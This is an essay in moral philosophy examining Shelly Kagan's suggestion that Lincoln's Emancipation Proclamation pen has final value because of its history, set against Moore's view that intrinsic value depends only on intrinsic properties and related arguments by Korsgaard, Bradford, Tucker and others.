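# Kagan's Lincoln pen: can a thing be valuable for its own sake because of its history?

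## Moore's view of intrinsic value and the two distinctions it runs together

Shelly Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order freeing the slaves of the rebelling American states, may be valuable for its own sake because of that use. If Kagan is right, the English philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) was wrong to hold that a thing's value for its own sake depends only on what it is like in itself.

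### Final value and instrumental value

Much of what people call good is good because it leads to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a chain of questions. Helping others in time of need is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If asked what is good about their being pleased, many people would answer that it just is good.

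Whatever is at the end of such a chain has *final value*, the value a thing has for its own sake. The earlier links have *instrumental value*, the value a thing has as a means to something else. Instrumental value is a kind of *derivative value*, which a thing has because something else has value. A thing can have both final and instrumental value. Knowledge, for example, may be good for its own sake and also help people build bridges.

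A thing can have derivative value without being a means to anything. Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, imagines a man called Rudolph who values his wedding ring for the sake of its association with his marriage. He does not use the ring to get anything, but he does not value it for its own sake either. So we cannot show that an old ring or pen has final value just by showing that it has no use.

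### Intrinsic and extrinsic properties

An *intrinsic property* is one that a thing has whatever else exists, such as its shape or material. An *extrinsic* (or relational) *property* is one that a thing has through its relation to other things, such as being loved, being the last of its kind, or having been used by Lincoln. A thing's own parts do not count as other things here. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) points out that having four seats is an internal property of a car. Similarly, having a steel nib would be an intrinsic property of a pen.

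Value *supervenes* on certain properties when it cannot differ unless they differ. Even final value supervenes on something. A pleasant experience, for example, may be good for its own sake and still be good because it is pleasant. "Because" here refers to the feature that makes the experience good, not to a further good it brings about. Moore and Kagan can agree on all of this, but they disagree about which properties final value supervenes on.

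### Moore's thesis

In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) calls a kind of value intrinsic when the question whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". He meant both that the same thing cannot have the value in some circumstances and lack it in others, and that anything exactly like a thing that has the value must have it to exactly the same degree.

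The first clause is too strong, because the intrinsic properties of ordinary objects can change, as when a pen rusts. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suspect that Moore made this mistake because he was thinking mostly about patches of colour, which could hardly lose their colour and remain the same patches. They allow a thing's intrinsic value to change when its intrinsic properties do, which does not affect the second clause.

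The "must" in the second clause is also very strong. Moore thought that anything exactly like a good or beautiful thing would be equally good or beautiful even in a universe with quite different causal laws, just as anything exactly like a given yellow patch would still be yellow there. This is stronger than saying that exact duplicates never happen to differ in value, which would be true if no valuable thing had a duplicate. Moore admitted that he did not know what sort of necessity this is, since he could not see how to deduce it from logic.

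Suppose, then, that a craftsman makes a second pen that matches Lincoln's down to the last scratch, and puts it away in a drawer. The two pens have the same intrinsic value. That follows from Moore's definition alone, and a definition settles nothing about whether Lincoln's pen is valuable for its own sake. For that Moore needs the further claim that all final value is intrinsic value, a view that goes by the name of *intrinsicalism*. If intrinsicalism is true, the copy has exactly as much final value as the original. *Conditionalism* is the rival view that some final value depends on extrinsic properties. (Moore spoke freely of objects, states and types of object as having intrinsic value; W. D. Ross later held that only facts can have it.)

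Moore had already proposed a test for this sort of value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). The test is to imagine the thing existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would be good. He wanted it to catch the common mistake of treating something people cannot do without as good in itself. Money, for example, fails the test because there would be nothing good about a universe containing only banknotes. Bradley (2006) explains in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value* how the test is connected to the thesis. If a thing's intrinsic properties are the ones it has in isolation, and its value depends on those alone, then it would keep its value if it were alone in the universe.

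Lincoln's pen does badly on this test. In a universe without Lincoln, the Proclamation or slaves to free, it is just a pen that nobody will ever use. But this is weak evidence against Kagan, because anyone who thinks the pen's final value comes from its history will expect the pen to lack that value without the history.

### Reasons for accepting the thesis

Intrinsicalism appeals partly because it sounds like a truism. Bradley grants that the dependence of intrinsic value on intrinsic properties has "an air of self-evidence", since it seems to be one thing people mean when they call something good in itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen blame careless language. They argue that the quick step from "valuable for its own sake" to "valuable in itself" is invalid. They seem right, because the first phrase excludes only value that a thing has for the sake of something else, and it takes an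 argument to show that the remaining value cannot depend on anything else.

Moore's argument starts from the observation that people who insist that goodness is objective usually want something more than objectivity. Suppose someone claims that one type of human being is "better" than another only in the sense that evolution tends to increase its numbers. Being better in this sense is objective, since it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Yet people who insist that goodness is objective would reject this account as firmly as they reject the view that goodness is a matter of taste. Moore thought this was because, on both accounts, the same type could be better in some circumstances and worse in others. He concluded that they really want intrinsic value, which stays the same when a thing's circumstances change.

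Moore's argument is a good reason to think that some important value is intrinsic, but a weaker reason to think that all final value is. The evolutionary account is repellent because it implies that a change of climate could change which people are better. The pen's value is more stable, since no later change can undo the fact that Lincoln signed with it. The pen would have lacked that value if he had picked up a different one, but Moore's argument gives no special reason to find this intolerable.

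A more serious worry is that if a thing is good only because of its relation to something else, perhaps the goodness really lies in that other thing. But a thing's value can depend on something else without depending on that other thing's value. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley discussed a rare stamp, whose rarity depends on there being few others like it. The absence of other stamps is hardly a good from which this one could derive its value. The pen's case is much less clear, because what Lincoln did with it was itself a great good, and the pen's value may derive from that.

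The chain of questions does not by itself favour Moore either. Philosophers often argue that the chain must end somewhere to avoid an endless regress. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this proves, at most, that some things have final value, and leaves open which of their properties that value supervenes on.

Parsons (2016), in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, argues that if any extrinsic property can make a thing valuable, then everything is valuable. He supposes that it is good that there are things made of chocolate. There are such things exactly when there are things *such that something is made of chocolate*, so it is also good that there are things with this second property. But everything has that property, including a piece of carob, so the carob is valuable too. People who call chocolate valuable and carob worthless cannot accept this, so Parsons concludes that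 they must have intrinsic properties in mind.

The argument shows that a conditionalist has to exclude some extrinsic properties, but not that she has to exclude them all. Everything has the property of being such that Lincoln signed with something, whereas only one pen has the property of being what he signed with. A conditionalist can admit the second property and exclude the first, though she has to explain where she draws the line. Parsons himself allows that some extrinsic properties could be valuable as ends.

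### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Philosophers have traditionally contrasted intrinsic value with instrumental value, as though a thing had to be good either in itself or as a means. Korsgaard, in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983, reprinted 1996), argued that this contrast combines two distinctions. The first is between final value, which a thing has as an end, and instrumental value, which it has as a means. The second is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from some other source. If the two are separate, a thing can be good as an end even though its goodness comes from something outside it.

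Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations. Parsons supplies examples for three of them, and Korsgaard for the one in dispute.

| | Owed to an intrinsic property | Owed to an extrinsic property |
|---|---|---|
| **Final value** | a state of pleasure | a mink coat, an enamelled frying pan |
| **Instrumental value** | a piece of chocolate | a dollar note |

A dollar note buys things because of the banks and shops around it, whereas chocolate gives pleasure because of its own properties. A strict follower of Moore might object that chocolate also needs somebody to taste it, and Langton classes all instrumental value as extrinsic for a similar reason, since it comes from a thing's effects. The case of the pen depends on the coat and the frying pan rather than the chocolate, because an intrinsicalist has to say that nothing belongs where the table puts the coat and the pan.

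Korsgaard's argument about the coat, which Tucker quotes at length in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, begins with how people behave. Those who want a mink coat would not exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka kept the cold out better. Someone might list the coat among the things she has always wanted, next to travel or peace of mind. This is how people treat ends. But if people did not feel the cold, nobody would care about coats. Similarly, people choose a gorgeously enamelled frying pan partly for its own sake, but "under the condition" of its usefulness, which is an extrinsic property.

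The wish list shows only that people *value* the coat as an end, and they can be wrong to do so. Langton's miser, for example, is foolish to value money for its own sake. (Something can also be valuable without being valued, as penicillin was valuable as a means for millennia before anyone valued it.) Korsgaard therefore needs the further premise that lovers of mink are not making the miser's mistake, and an intrinsicalist will not grant that without argument.

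### Value-making features and the source of their power

Korsgaard also had a more general argument. Following Kant, she held that our ends get their goodness from our interest in them and our rational choice of them. Because interest and choice lie outside the things we choose, the value of those things is extrinsic, even when we choose them for their own sakes.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that "source" is ambiguous. It may mean the features of a thing that make it valuable, on which its value supervenes. Or it may mean whatever gives those features the power to make it valuable, which they call the constitutive grounds of the value. They explain the difference by an analogy with chess. When a player moves a bishop along an open diagonal, the move is legal because of the kind of piece it is, where it stands and what lies in its way, all of which an opponent can check by looking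 at the board. The move is also legal because of the conventions that define chess. These conventions explain why those features suffice for a legal move, but they are not a further feature of the position.

Preferences can play the same role as the conventions. If things are good only because people prefer them, and people prefer a certain vase for its shape, then the vase's value supervenes on its shape, and the preference explains why shape counts. An exact copy would have the same shape and so the same value. By Moore's definition this value is intrinsic, even though its source, the preference, is outside the vase. Korsgaard's premise about interest and choice is therefore compatible with intrinsicalism.

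Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen acknowledge that the analogy has a limit. The bishop's move would be illegal under different conventions, but if preferences are to ground intrinsic value, people who like the vase must confer value on it even in imagined circumstances where nobody likes it. Moore would have resisted this. He held that no value resting on feelings could be intrinsic, since an exact copy of the thing might exist in a universe where nobody had the feeling. His argument fails if our actual preferences extend to the copy in that universe too, but it is fair to wonder whether they can. The distinction does not depend on the answer. A person who wants to protect the vase for its own sake will give its shape as her reason, and will not normally mention that she prefers it.

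This objection doesn't affect the coat and the frying pan, since their usefulness is one of the features that supposedly make them valuable. It fails even more clearly against the pen. An admirer asked what is special about the pen will answer that Lincoln signed the Proclamation with it. That is an extrinsic property of the pen, and it corresponds to the bishop's position on the board, not to the rules of chess. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, who find Korsgaard's confusion elsewhere in Kagan's work, accept historical examples of this kind and add a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, Napoleon's hat, and a gun from Verdun. Lincoln's pen and the copy in the drawer share all their intrinsic properties, and the same people, with the same preferences and conventions, encounter both. If Lincoln's pen has final value that the copy lacks, the difference must come from its history, whatever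 gives history the power to make a thing valuable.

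## Kagan's argument from the pen

Nobody disputes that Lincoln's pen once had great instrumental value, since it was the means by which a great deal of good came into the world. That use is over. In a passage that Tucker quotes at length, Kagan suggests that the pen has nevertheless become "something we could reasonably value for its own sake", and that "its destruction would diminish the value of the world as such". His argument has four steps:

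1. Lincoln's pen has final value.
2. It has this value, wholly or mostly, because Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation with it.
3. Having served Lincoln in this way is an extrinsic property of the pen.
4. So some final value depends on extrinsic properties.

The third step is hard to dispute, and the conclusion follows from the first three, so an intrinsicalist has to reject the first or the second. Someone might accept that the pen has final value but attribute that value to its workmanship or age. To test this, suppose that the same maker produced a twin of Lincoln's pen in the same week, and that the two still match in every intrinsic property. The twin is just as old and just as well made. If losing Lincoln's pen would still be worse, for reasons unrelated to its uses, the difference must come from its history.

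Lincoln's pen has uses that the twin lacks, such as drawing visitors and fetching a high price. Bradley reports that Kagan thinks his claim may hold even if we ignore the pen's present usefulness to historians, collectors and curators. We can set these uses aside by supposing that somebody switched the labels long ago, so that visitors now admire the twin, historians study it, and Lincoln's pen lies unrecognised in a drawer. Anyone who still thinks Lincoln's pen is the one worth saving is not thinking of its usefulness. Intuitions are weaker here, though, and people who feel that a relic nobody can identify is worth nothing have a reason to doubt the first step.

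The passage also conflates the claim that it is reasonable to value the pen for its own sake with the claim that the world is better for containing it. Bradley thinks the first claim could be true without the second, because the pen might deserve a certain sort of treatment without adding any value to the world. He therefore asks Kagan to show that the pen makes the world better "just by being around". Comparing the pen with a duplicate doesn't settle this, because a curator may owe Lincoln's pen more care than its twin even if the two contribute equally to the world's total value, or contribute nothing.

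Kagan is very tentative. He writes that "we might want to suggest" that the pen has final value, and he asks readers only to "leave open the possibility" that final value rests partly on relational properties. He is also open to the reply that the value really belongs to a fact about the pen. But even this modest conclusion would undermine Moore's claim that final value must depend only on intrinsic properties. If we should leave the possibility open, then intrinsicalism isn't the truism it sounds like, and its defenders need an argument for it.

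### Final value that depends on usefulness

Kagan's weaker claim is that final value can depend on extrinsic properties. His stronger claim is that it can depend on one extrinsic property in particular, namely a thing's instrumental value. He takes the pen to support both. "Stripped of its instrumental history", he writes, the pen probably has no [final] value at all. (The brackets mark a change of wording, since Kagan's own term for final value is "intrinsic value".)

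One can accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger. If Princess Diana's dress has final value, that is because she owned it, and nobody supposes that the dress was a means to some great good. The pen is harder to classify because it has two relevant extrinsic properties, which Bradley lists separately. It is historically important, and it helped cause something good, the freedom of the slaves.

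We can test which of these matters by comparing Lincoln's pen with one that a governor used to sign his state's ordinance of secession. The secession pen is also historically important, but it helped to cause a war in defence of slavery. If it has as much final value as Lincoln's, then that value comes from historical importance, and the example supports only the weaker claim. If it has much less, the good that Lincoln's pen brought about must matter as well. A museum would probably guard both pens carefully, but this doesn't show that both have final value. Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, says that it seems important to preserve Nazi memorabilia, though perhaps for what they help us remember and not for their own sake. The same could be true of the secession pen.

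The stronger claim sounds almost contradictory, because "for its own sake" and "as a means" are supposed to be opposites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resolves the apparent contradiction by distinguishing two ways in which being a means can give a thing value. Suppose A is a means to B. If A's value merely reflects B's, it is instrumental value of the ordinary, nonfinal kind. But A might also be valuable in its own right because it is a means to B, whatever B's value, and this value would be final. The distinction shows that the stronger claim is coherent, but not that anything has this kind of final value, and Tucker denies that the pen does.

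Kagan's other examples, a capable racing car and culinary skill, support the stronger claim in a way that the pen cannot, because they are useful now, while the pen's usefulness is in the past. An enthusiast may think that a superb racing car is worth preserving for its own sake because of how fast it can go and how well it corners. People admire a great cook's skill even while the cook is asleep, but they admire it as an ability to produce delicious meals. If humans had no sense of taste, the same hand movements would be pointless. The admiration doesn't depend on a famous owner or a great event in either case, so a critic can't attribute it to reverence for relics.

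The car is less useful than the pen against Moore. An exact duplicate of the car on an airless planet could do nothing, because its engine would not run. If the duplicate has less final value for that reason, then final value depends on a thing's surroundings, as Kagan suggests. But an intrinsicalist can reply that we admire the car's engineering, which the duplicate shares. This reply is plausible for the car but much less so for the pen, since Lincoln's pen is not remarkable in how it is made.

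A common way to look for a thing's final value is to set aside everything it is good for and see what value remains. If the stronger claim is true, this method would not work for the pen, because setting aside what the pen was good for would also remove the basis of its final value. Kagan concludes that the traditional contrast between the two kinds of value would then be mistaken.

### Rare stamps and other unique things

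Kagan also argues from uniqueness. He says many people are attracted to the view that an object's final value depends partly on how rare it is, or whether it is unique. Whether a thing is unique depends on what else exists, so uniqueness is an extrinsic property. He adds that uniqueness seems to enhance the value only of things that already have some final value. Bradford illustrates the need for this restriction with a toothbrush that comes out of a faulty machine curled like a corkscrew. It is unique, but nobody would think it valuable for its own sake.

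Beardsley gave an earlier example of the same kind in 1965, a rare stamp from a sheet with part of the picture upside down. He was probably thinking of the Inverted Jenny, an American stamp of 1918 whose aeroplane is upside down on a single sheet of a hundred.

Bradford says Beardsley considered the stamp valuable for its own sake, whereas Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say he declined to draw that conclusion. On their account, he held back because the Post Office could take away the stamp's value without altering the stamp, by printing a few hundred million more. They reply that this is a reason to deny that the stamp has final value only if final value has to depend on intrinsic properties, which is the point in dispute.

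Copying an object can end its uniqueness but doesn't change its history. If uniqueness adds value, making an exact copy of a unique vase makes the original less valuable. Lincoln's pen is still the pen he signed with, however many copies there are. The two examples therefore need separate defences, and uniqueness is harder to defend.

Michael Zimmerman asked why rarity should make a stamp valuable for its own sake when other relational properties, such as helping people to communicate, make it valuable only as a means. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry but point out that it arises for intrinsic properties too, since some of these give a thing final value and others do not. Persson (2001) noticed that although rarity seems to make good things better, a hideous clear-cut in a forest is no worse for being the only one of its kind. If uniqueness simply magnified whatever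 final value a thing already had, it should magnify bad value as well.

### Bradford's objection about the violins

Bradford argues that uniqueness does not add final value. She starts from the principle that there is some reason to promote anything that has final value, even if other reasons outweigh that one. This principle is widely accepted, including by Kagan. If uniqueness adds final value, then there is some reason to promote it, and Bradford considers how a person might do this.

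Printing more inverted stamps would only make them less rare. Painting a suburban front door an unusual colour makes a house unique, but people do it to express their taste, and the uniqueness is a by-product. Painting green and white stripes on a Stradivarius violin would make it differ even more from other violins, but nobody has any reason to do that. About 650 of these instruments survive, and destroying all but one would make the last one unique. So if uniqueness adds value, there is some reason to destroy the others, and some reason to kill all but one of the last giant pandas. Bradford thinks there is no reason at all to do such things.

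The obvious reply is that uniqueness adds very little value, so the loss of 649 violins outweighs the gain so heavily that we never notice the reason to destroy them. Bradford answers that the last Stradivarius would call for far more protection than any one of the present 650, which musicians carry in taxis. She says she would take a bullet for the last one, but perhaps not for one of several. If the strength of our reasons depends on the amount of value at stake, uniqueness must add a great deal.

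Invented figures illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a Stradivarius is worth 100 while others exist, and the last one is worth 300. When two are left, they are worth 200 together, so smashing one would improve the world by 100. If the last one is worth 101, smashing one of the two is clearly a bad idea, but the survivor deserves hardly more protection than before. If the last one is worth just under 200, neither result follows, but the survivor's gain in value is still a strong reason to smash the other violin, and the loss of that violin only narrowly outweighs it.

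A defender of Kagan's example could give up the principle about promotion. Perhaps we have reason to respect or care for some valuable things, but not to make more of them. Bradford replies that the defender must still explain why we have reason to preserve unique things but not to create them, and why the reason to preserve them becomes so much stronger when only one is left.

Her own explanation is that the violins have *irreplaceable value*. Many properties, such as pleasantness, can also belong to new things, so a pleasant dessert tomorrow makes up for one forgone today. But nothing new can have the property of being painted by Monet, because Monet is dead. When a thing is valuable because of a property that nothing new can have, its value is irreplaceable. New paintings might make up for the amount of value lost in a fire, but not for the kind. Since no one can produce more of this value,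 the reasons it gives us are reasons to preserve the things that have it.

Irreplaceability also comes in degrees. Bradford suggests that the strength of the reason to protect each violin is roughly 100/*x*, where *x* is the number left, so it is 50 when two remain and 100 when one does. If these figures measured amounts of value, the total would be 100 however many violins survived, and smashing one of the last two would not reduce it. Bradford avoids this result by saying that rarity raises the degree to which a violin's value is irreplaceable, without adding to the amount of value. She says little about why a higher degree should give us stronger reasons to protect the violin.

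This account fits Lincoln's pen well, because no other pen can now become the one that signed the Proclamation. Bradford explicitly accepts that extrinsic properties other than uniqueness can give things final value, so her objection does not support Moore or undermine the argument from the pen.

In a later refinement of her view, Bradford (2024) proposes in *Irreplaceable Value* that properties like having belonged to Lincoln or to Fred Astaire make things valuable only by giving them some more general property, such as being antique. It would be extravagant to treat each of millions of such properties as a basic source of value. But being antique can't be what sets Lincoln's pen apart, since its twin is equally antique. A conditionalist needs a general property that Lincoln's pen has and its twin lacks, such as having played a part in a great event, and that property is also extrinsic.

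The principle about promotion also has an odd consequence for the pen. If signing the Proclamation gives a pen final value, Lincoln apparently had some reason to sign it with a dozen pens, a few strokes each, and so leave a dozen relics. This is much easier to accept than a reason to smash violins. A conditionalist might also say that the dozen pens would have shared the value that the one pen now has.

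### Why care about intrinsic value?

Kagan's further argument against Moore starts from subjectivism, the view that nothing would be valuable if nobody valued it. If subjectivism is true, he argues, all final value depends partly on a thing's relation to the people who value it, so none of it is intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that he confuses the features that make a thing valuable with what gives those features their power to do so, the same confusion they find in Korsgaard.

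If final value and intrinsic value do differ, a natural compromise would be to keep the term "intrinsic value" for the value a thing has because of its intrinsic properties alone. Kagan rejects this compromise because he doubts that this kind of value is worth studying. He asks why it should interest us more than the value a thing has because of its relational properties alone, or its "17-place properties" alone. (A 17-place property would relate seventeen things, just as being taller than relates two.) He would rather use "intrinsic value" to mean final value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen don't adopt his terminology, but they agree that final value is what matters in practice, since it bears on how we should treat things.

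Parsons thinks the comparison with 17-place properties is a mistake. Being famous and being cubical are both properties of one thing, but being famous is extrinsic. So how many places a property has is separate from whether it is intrinsic, and the fact that it is silly to study 17-place value doesn't show that it is silly to study intrinsic value. But Parsons agrees that Kagan's question is a good one even without the comparison.

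He answers with the argument that if chocolate is valuable, then so are carob and everything else. In the crucial step, he reasons that if it is good that there are things of one kind, and there are things of that kind exactly when there are things of another, then it is good that there are things of the other kind. "Exactly when" has to mean more than that both kinds happen to exist. Otherwise, if it is good that there is pleasure, it would also be good that there is pain, since the world contains both. The step about chocolate meets this requirement, because neither kind of thing could exist without the other.

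Parsons compares this with a puzzle about change. If a thing changes whenever it gains or loses any property, then the Great Pyramid changes when the tide washes away the last sandcastle on the English coast, because it loses the property of being such that there is a sandcastle there. Philosophers deal with this by distinguishing changes in a thing's intrinsic properties from trivial changes like this one. Parsons thinks we need the same distinction for value, and that people who call chocolate valuable and carob worthless already rely on it. They can't mean that chocolate has final value, because they value it as a means to pleasure, and only a "chocolate fetishist" would value it as an end.

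If this works, intrinsic value helps make sense of how we talk about useful things. But that doesn't support Moore's thesis, which was about final value, and Parsons doesn't claim it does. It is also doubtful that people usually have intrinsic value in mind. A perfect forgery of a dollar note has all the intrinsic properties of a genuine one, but people call the genuine note valuable and the forgery worthless, and would still do so after learning how good the forgery was.

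## Whether the value belongs to the pen or to a fact about it

An intrinsicalist can agree with Kagan that a fire in the museum might destroy something of final value, and that it had this value because of what Lincoln did, but deny that this thing is the pen. She may say that final value belongs instead to a *state of affairs*, the sort of thing that a "that" clause expresses. Here, the state of affairs is that a pen with which Lincoln signed the Proclamation exists. The signing is an extrinsic property of the pen, but it is part of this state of affairs. Without the signing, we would have a different state, such as that an old pen exists. The state's value therefore depends only on what is internal to it, as Moore required.

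This is a *reduction*, the claim that an object's final value is really the intrinsic value of a state of affairs involving it. The state that Lincoln's pen exists includes the signing, while the state that its twin exists does not, so Moore's thesis allows the two states to differ in value even though the pens match exactly. Similarly, for Princess Diana's dress or Napoleon's hat, the valuable state includes the famous owner. The philosopher John O'Neill suggested that a wilderness may be valuable because no human being has touched it, in which case the valuable state includes the absence of people.

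According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, Kagan gives no reason to reject this reduction and seems to think it might well succeed. They think its success would leave his example with little point, since the final values he discovered would all turn out to be intrinsic values of states. That is a little harsh. Even a successful reduction would show that nobody can tell which pen is worth saving by examining the pens, and this would inform anyone who took Moore's thesis to be about objects. But a version of the thesis would survive, so Kagan needs an answer to the reduction if he wants to refute the thesis and not just limit its scope.

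### Why only facts or states might be good

Ross held in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that most adjectives describe what he called substances, meaning particular things such as a pen or a person. But he thought that "good", strictly speaking, applies only to the fact that a thing has some quality or stands in some relation. If an enamelled frying pan seems good for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross would place the value in the fact that the pan plays a certain role in our lives. He could then say that the pan has only derivative value, through its connection with that fact, and say the same of Lincoln's pen.

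Tucker (2024), in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, uses pleasure to support Ross. If it is good that Lucy is pleased, the goodness belongs to the fact that she is pleased. It cannot belong to pleasure as a general property, because there is nothing good about a property that nobody has. Nor can it belong to Lucy, because she does not become more valuable when she is pleased.

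This is convincing about pleasure, but it doesn't show that pens can't be good as well. Tucker has a further argument for that, which starts with Linus, a man who is good because he is kind. If so, it must also be good that Linus is kind. In general, whenever an object is good because of some feature, the fact that it has that feature is also a good state of affairs. Tucker thinks we have to choose between these two goods, because accepting both would count the same value twice.

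The general principle is harder to accept for relics than for kindness, where it seems undeniable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples include a gun from Verdun, one of the bloodiest battles of the First World War. If the gun has final value because a soldier used it there, the principle implies that it is good that a soldier used it there, and few people would agree. The difficulty is easy to miss with Lincoln's pen because the signing was a good thing anyway. Tucker could reply that the gun has no final value, or that the good state is that a gun from Verdun still exists. The second reply is more promising, but it departs from the Linus case, where the good state is simply that Linus is kind.

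In *The Nature of Intrinsic Value* (2001), Michael Zimmerman argues that a thing has final value only if its value does not derive from anything else. He thinks a state of pleasure is good just by being the state it is, so there is no helpful answer to why it is good. Kagan, however, can explain why the pen is good by citing its connection to Lincoln and the Proclamation. Zimmerman concludes that the pen's value is derivative, and that the final value lies in a state that already includes this history.

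But O'Neill's wilderness, like Beardsley's rare stamp, is valuable because of an absence, and that absence is not a further good from which its value could derive. Zimmerman needs to show that when a thing's value depends on an extrinsic feature, rather than an intrinsic one, the value always belongs to something else, which conditionalists deny.

### Counting the pen twice

Invented figures show why Tucker wants to choose between the pen and the fact that it exists. Suppose the pen is worth 10 and everything else in the museum is worth 90. A fire that destroys only the pen should then reduce the total from 100 to 90. But if the fact that the pen exists is worth another 10, the total starts at 110 and the fire reduces it by 20. Tucker complains that goods would come "two for the price of one".

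Mistakenly counting the pen's value twice would affect decisions. Suppose a charity can either rescue the pen, which is worth 10, or give some hospital patients a pleasant outing worth 15. The patients' pleasure is a state of affairs, so we count it once. The outing is worth more than the pen, but counting the pen twice would raise its value to 20 and favor rescuing it instead.

This shows that we must not add both values, but not which one to drop. Perrine (2023) points out in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* that the same problem arises even if only states of affairs are valuable. To adapt his example, suppose a day consists of a pleasant lunch worth 10, and a haircut and a bus ride each worth nothing. The lunch, the lunch together with the haircut, and the lunch together with the bus ride are all parts of the day. Each of these parts is worth 10, so adding them up gives 30 for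 a day worth only 10.

To avoid this sort of over-counting, Perrine distinguishes *basic* final value from the final value that a thing has because of its connection with other things of final value. The lunch has basic value and the larger parts don't, so we don't add the larger parts' value to the value that explains it. A conditionalist can likewise say that the pen has the basic value and that the state that the pen exists is good only because the pen is, which makes the museum worth 100 again.

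Perrine gives priority to the state because he thinks no object has final value without some valuable state about it. Even if that is true, it shows only that the two values go together, which they would also do if the state got its value from the object. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint* (2019), admits that worries about double counting may not be decisive. He then favors the state because "that Linus is kind" mentions what is good about Linus, whereas "Linus" does not. But mentioning the feature that makes something valuable does not show which thing it makes valuable.

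### Which state is the valuable one?

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that the reduction gets the explanation backwards, because the state gets its value from the object. If it is good that the wilderness exists, they say, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that a valuable object always makes its own existence valuable. Kant held that a person can judge a thing beautiful without being committed to any view about the value of its existence. Similarly, we may think that nobody should destroy Diana's dress and yet not think that the world is better for containing it.

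Someone who reduces the pen's value to the value of a state also has to say which state. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen list several possibilities, each with different implications for the pen.

- **That the pen exists.** This fits Kagan's remark that losing the pen would make the world worse. It doesn't suit a curator who thinks she owes the pen great care but doubts that it adds anything to the world's value.
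- **That the pen continues to exist, given that it already does.** This explains why we have reason to preserve such a pen but not to produce one. It is hard to see, however, why its continuing to exist should be good if its existing is not. Perhaps its ceasing to exist would be bad instead. But then the pen's survival merely avoids an evil, and a world that never contained the pen lacks nothing.
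- **That Lincoln used the pen to sign the Proclamation.** Bradley suggests this state on behalf of Moore's view, and the philosopher Ingmar Persson proposed the same sort of reduction. Persson noted that it escapes the complaint about the cart and the horse, since Lincoln's using the pen is not good merely because the pen is a valuable object. But a fire cannot undo what Lincoln did. If all the value lies in this state, burning the pen destroys none of it.
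- **That nobody wilfully destroys the pen.** On this proposal a lightning strike would do no harm. The state would also obtain in a world where the pen had never existed, since nobody can destroy a pen that isn't there.

The third proposal sounds more plausible for Lincoln's pen than it should. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find it strange to call Diana's having owned a certain dress a valuable state of affairs, but there is nothing strange about saying it is good that Lincoln signed the Proclamation. His signing it would have been just as good with a different pen, though, so its value gives us no reason to think that his using this one was valuable.

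If the value belongs to a state, that state could be about this particular pen or about some pen or other. Suppose Lincoln had signed with two pens and a fire destroyed one of them. It would still be true that a pen he signed with exists, so the state about some pen or other would be as valuable as before. An intrinsicalist who thinks the loss matters has to say that the valuable state is about the particular pen.

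She might reply that no single state stands out because ordinary talk about relics is loose and different people value different states. But whether a fire or a lightning strike would be a loss at all depends on which state is valuable, so until she chooses one, her reduction doesn't specify what the pen's value is. The conditionalist explains this more simply by saying that we care about the pen and that our attitudes to all these states follow from that.

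### Promoting and cherishing

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention some practical reasons to reduce the value of things to the value of states of affairs. Logicians have developed good formal tools for sentences beginning "It is good that", and values are easier to add up if only one kind of thing has them. A more serious reason comes from the *fitting-attitude analysis*, the view that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude or response. If the attitude is preference, the reduction follows quickly, because a person who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers having or eating the apple, which is a state of affairs. The same goes for promoting, because we always promote a state of affairs.

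Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that valuable things merit a response, but deny that the fitting response is always to prefer or promote. We can also cherish, admire, respect or protect objects. For example, it is fitting to protect an untouched wilderness and to cherish and preserve Diana's dress. If value can consist in the fittingness of such responses, the main motive for reducing the value of objects to the value of facts about them disappears.

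Two examples support them. One is the judgement that Bartók's fourth string quartet is better than his third, which doesn't seem to mean that we should prefer that the fourth exist, or prefer to hear it. The other comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that someone who loves a gravely ill man may wish him a quick and merciful death. This suggests that caring about a thing is different from wanting it to exist.

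The diagnosis would fail if cherishing the pen were just a complicated set of preferences, such as wanting it to stay dry and wanting visitors not to touch it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this idea unpromising because attitudes like cherishing are too complex, but they say little more. Their case is stronger for love than for a curator's attitude to a pen, which is closer to a set of preferences.

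Zimmerman makes two replies. First, we can have the same attitudes toward states as toward objects. I may admire John for his display of courage, but this could be because I admire the display for its own sake and John only for the sake of the display. Second, the attitudes need not match. Even if we should treasure Diana's dress and value its history in some other way, we might still treasure the dress for the sake of its history.

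### Tropes and the meaning of "for its own sake"

In *Tropic of value* (2003), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen defend their position against a newer reduction, which uses *tropes* instead of states. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as this pen's having served Lincoln or the whiteness of one sheet of paper. They allow that tropes may have final value but deny that the final value of objects reduces to that of tropes.

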